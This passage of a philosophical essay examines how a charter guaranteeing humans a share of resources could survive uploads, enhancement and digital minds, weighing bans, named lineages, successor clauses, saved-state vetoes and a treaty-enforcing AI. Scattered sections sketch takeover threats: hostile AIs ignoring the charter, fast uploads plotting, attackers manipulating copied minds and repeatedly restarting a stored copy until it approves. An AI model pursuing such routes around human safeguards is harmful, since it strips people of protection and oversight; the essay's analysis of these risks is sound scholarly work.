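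Even if Buchanan is right about status, the judge might claim she is owed more if enhancement gave her richer pleasures and larger projects. Her claim could rest on David DeGrazia's tentative view, which Douglas (2012) describes in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, that all sentient beings have the same status but some are owed more because they have more interests, or stronger ones.

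This is a poor argument for changing the charter, whose makers promised one another equal shares, not shares in proportion to how much each could enjoy. Governments likewise don't set pensions according to how much pleasure pensioners get from them. But a poor argument can still win votes, especially if the person making it reasons far better than her audience.

Some philosophers think enhancement could lower a person's moral status. Jesse Gray understands moral status as vulnerability, and *Weak transhumanism* reports Gray's view that radical enhancement could act as a "moral status de-enhancer". An upload with backups on three continents is much less vulnerable than an unmodified person, so on a view like this unmodified people might have the stronger claim to protection.

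### Agar's warning about the unenhanced

Nicholas Agar thinks that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible and that this is a reason not to create them. When Buchanan asks for a description of one, Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to give it. If a certain kind of reasoning made someone a post-person, anybody who really understood it could do it, and so would already be a post-person. He concludes that we should defer to beings who think better than we do, as a moderately talented student defers to a mathematician who says that 0.999… equals 1.

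Agar then predicts that they would conclude there is a fourth level of moral status, above that of persons. Many philosophers recognise three levels, which belong to rocks, to animals such as sheep, and to persons. There is a vast range of possible minds above ours, so Agar thinks it would be surprising if the levels stopped at persons. He compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets and considers his own evidence stronger, because it rests on three cases instead of one. But one of the three is rocks, which have no moral status. If DeGrazia is right that sheep and persons have the same status, the only step left to extrapolate from is the one from no status to some.

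The appeal to deference is also much less convincing when shares are at stake. The mathematician gains nothing if the student believes her about 0.999…, whereas enhanced people would gain a great deal if others believed they mattered more. Agar says we should defer to them only if they are sincere, which unmodified voters may have no way of checking.

Agar thinks ordinary people would be in danger even if post-persons always behaved as morality requires. It is sometimes permissible to sacrifice a person in a supreme emergency, to prevent a disaster, but not in what Agar calls a supreme opportunity, to bring about a great benefit. This is why medical researchers can't perform lethal experiments on people, though they do perform them on monkeys. Agar suspects that persons are safe from such experiments only because nobody involved has a higher status. Post-persons might therefore be entitled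 to experiment on ordinary humans to cure their own diseases, and humans would make ideal subjects because they are closely related to post-persons.

On this explanation, your neighbour's gene therapy could make it permissible to experiment on you, even though nothing about you had changed. That seems a good reason to prefer the other explanation Agar considers, that people are protected because they can reason about what to do, an ability they would keep however clever their neighbours became.

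Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but doesn't accept that creating them would be wrong. Agar argues that ordinary people wouldn't receive enough in return for the added danger, just as monkeys rarely get the expensive treatments that researchers test on them. Douglas answers that people often mistreat monkeys, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so the proper comparison is with a world in which people treat animals exactly as they should. It isn't clear, he argues, that animals would be worse off in that world than in one without people.

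Douglas also thinks the harm could be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world of animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and he thinks it is far from obvious that creating them would be wrong. If post-persons began as ordinary people and remained the same people after the change, those people would benefit too.

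This reply may satisfy someone deciding whether enhancement is good overall. It is less comforting to a person who doesn't want to be enhanced, because she is still harmed even if someone else's good life outweighs the harm. The charter is meant to protect her whether or not the world as a whole improves.

### A threat from inside

The charter gives new digital minds no vote, so by law only humans can take the human share away. But uploads and enhanced people would have votes, and they could also have many of the powers that make people fear digital minds. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives speed and copying as two reasons why uploads might become very powerful. A faithful upload would be no kinder than the original person, so an uploaded ruthless politician would still be ruthless, and at 1,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of nearly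 three years to plot in each day.

Copying also weakens the best argument for letting all humans vote on amendments, which was that AIs would find billions of voters harder to manipulate than a few hundred legislators. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind until it found a weakness, then exploit it across the whole "copy clan". If each copy had a vote and 36 people had 10 billion copies, the attacker would need to find out what worked on at most 36 people, which might be easier than bribing a parliament.

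A lineage rule would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop enhanced people from persuading their neighbours. If 1% of humans were enhanced and each persuaded 50 others, together they would have 4.08 billion votes and could amend the charter without breaking a rule or claiming a higher moral status.

Some new digital minds might be safer for unmodified humans than uploads are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve a settlement, though they worry about whether it is right to engineer someone's consent. Engineers might in principle build a mind that wanted humans to keep their 10%. An upload already has the motives of the person who was scanned, which may include wanting a larger share. New minds would be safer only if engineers could reliably give them such motives and make them last, which is far from certain. If they can't, hostile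 AIs might ignore the charter without needing to win a vote.

Hanson responds to fears of a revolt by uploads by pointing out that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be targeted next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He says violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advises against banishing uploads or taxing them especially heavily. This advice is sensible if most uploads have biological parents, spouses and friends. It would be harder to follow in the world he predicts, where 278 million copies of one lawyer would have the same mother and most might never have spoken to her.

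## Can a commitment be written to survive these changes?

The model charter runs into trouble partly because its makers wrote "human" without defining it. Suppose they revise the text while everyone is still plainly human and ask a lawyer for a more durable version. She could forbid the changes that cause the trouble, or accept that people will change and write rules that still work afterwards.

### Forbidding the changes

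If nobody uploads, officials never have to decide whether an upload is human. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) takes a similar preventive approach in its draft treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Member countries would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that somebody had deliberately altered in a heritable way. No country could join and opt out of parts of the treaty.

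The three health lawyers had several reasons, including the danger to the children, but one bears directly on the charter. They predict that a new "posthuman" species would see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might kill the posthumans first out of fear. If they are right, no settlement between the two groups would last long, and the only safe course would be to prevent the posthumans from appearing.

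Their draft defines an embryo and a somatic cell but not a human. It doesn't need to, because it bans procedures, and an inspector can find out which procedures a clinic performed without a definition of a human. But a list of banned procedures can go out of date. Uploading involves no embryo, so Ana could be uploaded without breaking the treaty.

Many European countries already accept a ban of this kind. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights in force since 1999, allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they don't aim to change the genome of any descendants. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* warns that misuse of genetics could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". Under Article 13, the judge could not have her gene therapy, because she wasn't ill. She could have an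 implant or a brain scan, since neither alters a genome.

A committee began to re-examine the article in 2020 and decided against amending it. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) explain that accepted medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification, determine what counts as a disease. The WHO revises its classification (it dropped homosexuality in 1990), so the line between treatment and enhancement can shift without an amendment to the treaty. The ban also doesn't bind every European country. The Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, which defends the ban, lists Germany and the UK as outside the convention, though both prohibit heritable editing under their own laws.

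The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a different reason for restraint. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, he argues that people can respect one another as equals partly because nobody designed anybody else. A woman whose parents chose her traits might no longer see herself as the author of her own life, or as their equal. He thinks this gives us grounds for caution, based on how we understand ourselves as members of a species, but doesn't consider it a conclusive moral argument.

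Critics have found Habermas's argument unconvincing. A New Humanist article asks whether people denied a genetic protection against cancer would not also feel like victims of somebody's arbitrary will. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that a woman whose genes were chosen for her has as much choice about her life as she would if chance had picked them, and perhaps more if the changes extended her abilities. Wienmeister's *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* (2022) argues that critics who accuse Habermas of genetic determinism have misread him, because his argument doesn't depend on what genes cause people to do.

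The charter's makers need not settle most of this dispute. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* points out that Habermas's argument gives no reason to stop adults from modifying themselves, and Ana chooses her own scan. His worry applies better to an upload who edits a copy of herself before starting it, for example to make it enjoy contract law, because the copy would then share the authorship of its life with someone it remembers being.

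Bostrom also answers the prediction of genocide. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, not two species, and observes that peaceful societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence. The laws that stop them from enslaving one another don't depend on everyone having the same abilities. This is a fair answer about the judge but a weaker one about uploads, who might go from a small minority to a majority in a year. Bostrom makes an exception for beings capable of taking over the planet, and says that anyone who plans to create or become one must first make sure that it has humane inclinations. Neither he nor Annas and colleagues can offer evidence about how posthumans would behave, since none have ever existed.

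He adds that Western societies extended full moral status to women and to men without property without reducing anyone else's. But a fixed tenth of the world's resources is different, because each person gets less when more people qualify for it.

A ban keeps the makers, the keepers and the beneficiaries the same only if everyone obeys it. He Jiankui went to prison, but the twins whose genes he edited are still alive. If a secret laboratory uploaded a thousand people, officials could prosecute those responsible under the ban, but they would still have to decide whether the uploads have shares.

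It also places a heavier burden than any other design on people who want to change, above all on a dying woman like Ana, for whom a scan is the last hope. A narrower ban would burden them less. IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* raises the question of whether posthumans should be free to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. A charter could let Ana upload but forbid her to remove all of that feeling.

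### One share for each name

The makers could instead list all 8 billion of themselves by name on the day of adoption, and permanently give each lineage one share and one vote. Ana's upload would then gain nothing by making ten thousand copies of itself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies might reasonably hold some rights and responsibilities together, which might make such a rule fair. People already hold a woman responsible for what she did twenty years ago, and two running copies may have much more in common with each other than she has with her younger self.

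The list has to provide for children. If each newborn gets a new share, officials have to decide which new beings are newborn humans, and Mira's parents face the same problem again. If nobody gets a new share, children have to inherit their parents' shares, which soon become unequal. Suppose everyone starts with one share and marries into a family with the same number of children per couple. Each great-grandchild then holds eight shares if every couple has one child, but an eighth of a share, or one sixty-fourth as much, if every couple has four.

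Copying also causes trouble inside a lineage. After a harmless scan, Ana and her upload have one share and one vote between them. If the majority of a lineage decides how to use its share and vote, the upload can make nine copies and outvote Ana ten to one.

The design fails because a name can outlast everything it referred to. Engineers might replace Ana's upload with AI components, piece by piece, until nothing of her is left. Her lineage would still be on the list, with its share and its vote. Investors sometimes buy a company with no remaining business for its stock exchange listing, and an AI developer might likewise acquire old human names for their shares and votes.

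People who want to change lose almost nothing under this design, but it disadvantages newcomers, who either depend on an inheritance or get nothing.

### Protecting whoever needs a body

The charter could drop the word "human" and protect anyone who would die without a living body. Habermas describes moral rules as "a porous shell protecting a vulnerable body". A charter that applied this almost literally might guarantee everyone with such a body enough food, shelter, clean air and medicine, whatever kind of being they are and whoever their ancestors were.

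Shulman and Bostrom make a comparison that supports this. They say most people think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to keep, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. None of these has to prove a claim about personal identity to be protected.

Guaranteeing a fixed amount to each body also removes the incentive to keep others out of the reserve, because excluding them would not increase what anyone else receives.

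The rule is easy to apply to most people. It covers babies, people with dementia, the woman with the implant, and the man with the replaced brain, who still has to eat. Ana's upload and Mira don't qualify. The rule also covers more than 20 billion chickens. That may be tolerable when the benefit is food and clean air, and Bostrom and Shulman think a good outcome should help animals too, but it would be absurd if the benefit were a vote. So this design can identify beneficiaries, but the makers would need another rule to choose the keepers.

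Backups create the most awkward case. Suppose the man with the replaced brain stores a copy of his mind in case his body fails. If the copy would let him survive, he no longer needs his body to stay alive, so this sensible precaution makes him lose his guarantee. Officials could ignore backups and protect anyone who has a body, but then a new digital mind could qualify by having someone grow a body for it.

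Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could imprison, copy, alter or murder a digital mind, such as an upload, inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. They propose a service like those that protect children from abuse. Its inspectors could be digital minds that report whether they found a crime and then forget everything they saw. The charter could promise uploads this kind of protection without giving them any of the human reserve.

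Under this design, a woman gives up her material guarantee when she uploads. That is reasonable if she can then live on very little, but the first uploads would be so expensive to run that losing the guarantee would ruin them.

### Saying who succeeds whom

States that break up can agree who takes over the old debts, and companies can do the same when they merge. The charter could include a successor clause that sets out in advance what happens to a person's rights and duties when she uploads, divides or merges. The example below is invented.

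| Event | Her share | Her vote | Her debts and promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys her body | Passes to the upload | Passes to the upload after five years | The upload owes them |
| She survives the scan | She decides beforehand how to divide it | She keeps it | Both owe them until one of them pays |
| Her upload copies itself | The copies divide the upload's part | The copies divide whatever vote the upload had | All the copies owe them |
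| Thieves copy her upload | The upload keeps it | The upload keeps it | The stolen copies owe nothing |
| She fuses with another person | The new mind gets both shares | The new mind gets one vote | The new mind owes both sets |
| She fuses with an AI system | The new mind gets her share | Lapses unless a court restores it | The new mind owes them |

The last three columns correspond roughly to the beneficiary, the keeper and the maker. A successor clause is attractive mainly because it can treat these roles separately. Ana's neighbours could give her upload its share at once but wait five years before trusting it with a vote, without having to agree on whether it was Ana. The clause also stops an upload from outvoting the original person by copying itself, since the upload can only divide what it already has among its copies.

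The rules about fusion are harsh because, without them, a mind formed by fusing an AI system with 4,000,000,001 people could inherit all their votes and amend the charter by itself. But the same rules would take a vote away from a married couple who wanted to share one mind and had no interest in politics.

A successor clause fails in a slow merger because it depends on there being a day when one party stopped and another took over. If an AI system does 1% of Ana's thinking this year and 2% next year, there is no such day, and after a century it may do nearly all of her thinking without ever having triggered the rule about fusion. Setting a threshold, such as half of her thinking, would not help much, since nobody knows how to measure shares of thinking and she could stop just short of the threshold.

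Another problem is events that the drafters never imagined. The drafters could tell a court to treat such an event like the most similar case in the table, but that would give the court a good deal of power, and its judges would be among the later people whose judgment the makers distrusted.

The burden on people who want to change is moderate, and they can find out what it is before the scan, which they could not do if "human" were left undefined.

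### Asking an earlier self

Among their safeguards against harmful changes to digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman include a procedure in which earlier saved states approve or veto modifications after observing their effects. They give it one line. For Ana's upload it might go like this:

1. Before engineers modify the upload, they save a copy of it and leave the copy switched off.
2. The modified upload lives with the change for a year.
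3. The engineers start the saved copy, which still has the old values and remembers nothing of that year. It studies what happened and questions the modified upload.
4. If the copy approves, the change stays. If it refuses, the engineers undo the change.

The procedure guards against self-protecting motives. The upload could also guard against them by deciding before the change, but it might not foresee the results. The saved copy still has the old motives and can see the results before deciding which of its earlier instructions should stand.

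The last step, undoing the change, might require engineers to replace someone who has lived for a year and doesn't want to be replaced. If the change was large enough to make her a new person, carrying out the veto would kill her. The makers could let her live and take away only her claim to act for Ana, but then the lineage would have two members again.

The copy that gave the verdict also needs a future. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that minds that could live a long time but are likely to die very young may have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources. A mind that engineers run for an afternoon's work and then permanently shut down would be an extreme example.

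Doctors already know that a patient's earlier wishes can become outdated. The Oviedo Convention requires them to take account of wishes that a patient expressed before losing the ability to decide. But the Council of Europe explains that they needn't always follow those wishes, for instance if the patient expressed them long ago and medicine has since advanced. A saved state is better than a written instruction in one respect, because it can ask questions. But if Ana's upload has been running at 1,000 times human speed, the trial year contains 1,000 years of experience. A copy that spent just one hour reviewing each of those years would need 1,000 hours, and by the end its outlook might have shifted slightly from the one that qualified it to judge.

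The saved copy may also be a poor judge of the modified upload. If the modification made the upload much more intelligent, the copy will be in the same position as the Russian's wife, listening to an excellent argument that it can't check.

Approval from a stored copy is also very easy to manipulate. Anyone who controls the file can start the copy, try an argument, delete the result and start again. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one approval is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. So somebody independent would have to hold the file, and only the first answer could count.

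The makers would also have to choose which earlier self to ask. If each change needs only the approval of the version just before it, a hundred small changes could turn Ana's upload into something Ana would have hated. If the oldest version has a permanent veto, it may block every change, and people who want to change will need permission from an earlier self who understands them less each year.

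Bostrom and Shulman apply the idea to changes in a mind, but the charter's makers might want to give saved copies of themselves a veto over amendments. If advanced AI comes before uploading, however, they will adopt the charter before anyone can save a mind, and the oldest saved voters would date from years later. Unmodified people could hold the veto instead, but their opinions would also change over the generations. Someone born in 2100 may have an ordinary brain and still hold opinions that would have astonished everyone who voted for the charter.

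### Leaving it to a machine

If no later human can be relied on to keep the commitment, its makers could build an AI to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman call an AI that enforces agreements a "treaty bot", and they expect that engineers could copy one exactly, so that every copy had the same commitment. They say such bots could protect minority rights or tyrannical rule, for example.

Two parties who distrust each other could build a treaty bot together and make sure both understood it. This works only if neither can hide a flaw from the other. If one side is much cleverer, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less clever side design the bot and the cleverer side inspect it. In a settlement with new digital minds, humans would probably be the less clever side, so they would have to design a system with at least human-level intelligence. They could hardly do that without help from AI, and the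 help might come from the minds they were trying to restrain.

Even if engineers succeed in building a bot that resists later opinion, they still have to tell it who is human, and it will apply their definition long after they would have stopped. Suppose they write "living members of *Homo sapiens*", and a century later 6 billion of 8 billion people upload within a month. Everybody, including the 2 billion who stay biological, wants the uploads to keep their shares. A court might find a way to read the charter generously, and voters could amend it. But the bot would refuse to pay the uploads, because the engineers built it to resist such changes in opinion.

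The makers could tell the bot to obey a vote of all humans, but it would need to know who counted as human. They could also ask it to decide as they would have wished. This is the most flexible instruction, but it makes the bot the sole judge of what the makers would have wanted on questions where few of them had any opinion, such as fusion or stolen copies. It might judge wisely, but the makers would have to trust it a great deal, after starting out by refusing to trust their own descendants.

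Ulysses's crew knew when to untie him, but nobody can revise a treaty bot's fixed definition, so a sudden mass upload defeats it. What people lose by choosing to change also depends entirely on a sentence that someone wrote before they were born. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that several groups should jointly supervise autonomous security forces. But if those groups can overrule the bot, the makers must trust them to keep the commitment, just as they would have had to trust someone without the bot.

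### How much to settle early

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They would rather give people enough opportunity to reflect carefully and let the long-term future depend on what those people conclude. The six designs fit this advice to very different degrees.

| Design | Makers | Keepers | Beneficiaries | Can later people undo it? |
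|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on changes | Same kind of people, if all obey | Same kind of people, if all obey | Same kind of people, if all obey | Yes, but too late for those who died waiting |
| Named lineages | Survive as names | Whoever controls a name | Named people and their heirs | With difficulty, since every name has something to lose |
| Need for a body | Irrelevant | Chosen by another rule | Anyone who needs a living body | Yes, if another rule lets them |
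| Successor clause | Their duties pass on | Their votes pass on, within limits | Their shares pass on | Yes, for events that haven't happened yet |
| Saved-state veto | Return as copies, if anyone saved them | The copies | Chosen by another rule | Only if the copies agree |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Known only through their instructions | The AI | Whoever the instructions name | Perhaps never |

A ban is easier to reverse than the changes it prevents, even though it looks like the most rigid design. Voters can lift a ban on uploading next year, but if they allow uploading and regret it, they can't return 6 billion people to bodies that no longer exist. This favours a temporary rather than permanent ban on the most drastic changes, particularly those that take away a person's wish to change back. Annas and colleagues quote a 2002 report from the US National Research Council that recommended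 a legal ban on reproductive cloning and a fresh review of the science within five years.

Protection for people who need a body is the rule most likely to last. An overly generous rule would waste some resources on people who could have managed without them, but if the makers leave the protection out and later find it was needed, the people who needed it may already be dead. The rule also doesn't commit anyone to a theory of identity or a verdict on Mira.

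The lineage list and the successor clause are more useful as first drafts. They answer questions that will need some answer immediately after the first scan, but their drafters will never have met an upload. Both provisions could expire after twenty years unless voters renewed them. Madison's warning about expiry dates would still apply, but less would depend on the vote if the guarantee to people with bodies did not expire.

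Treaty-enforcing AI should come last, if at all. It would be much better suited to a short rule that nobody expects to regret, such as a ban on killing people for their resources, than to a definition of humanity.

Regular review would also seem very slow to fast uploads. The re-examination of Article 13 took 19 months, from November 2020 to June 2022, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as nearly 1,600 years.
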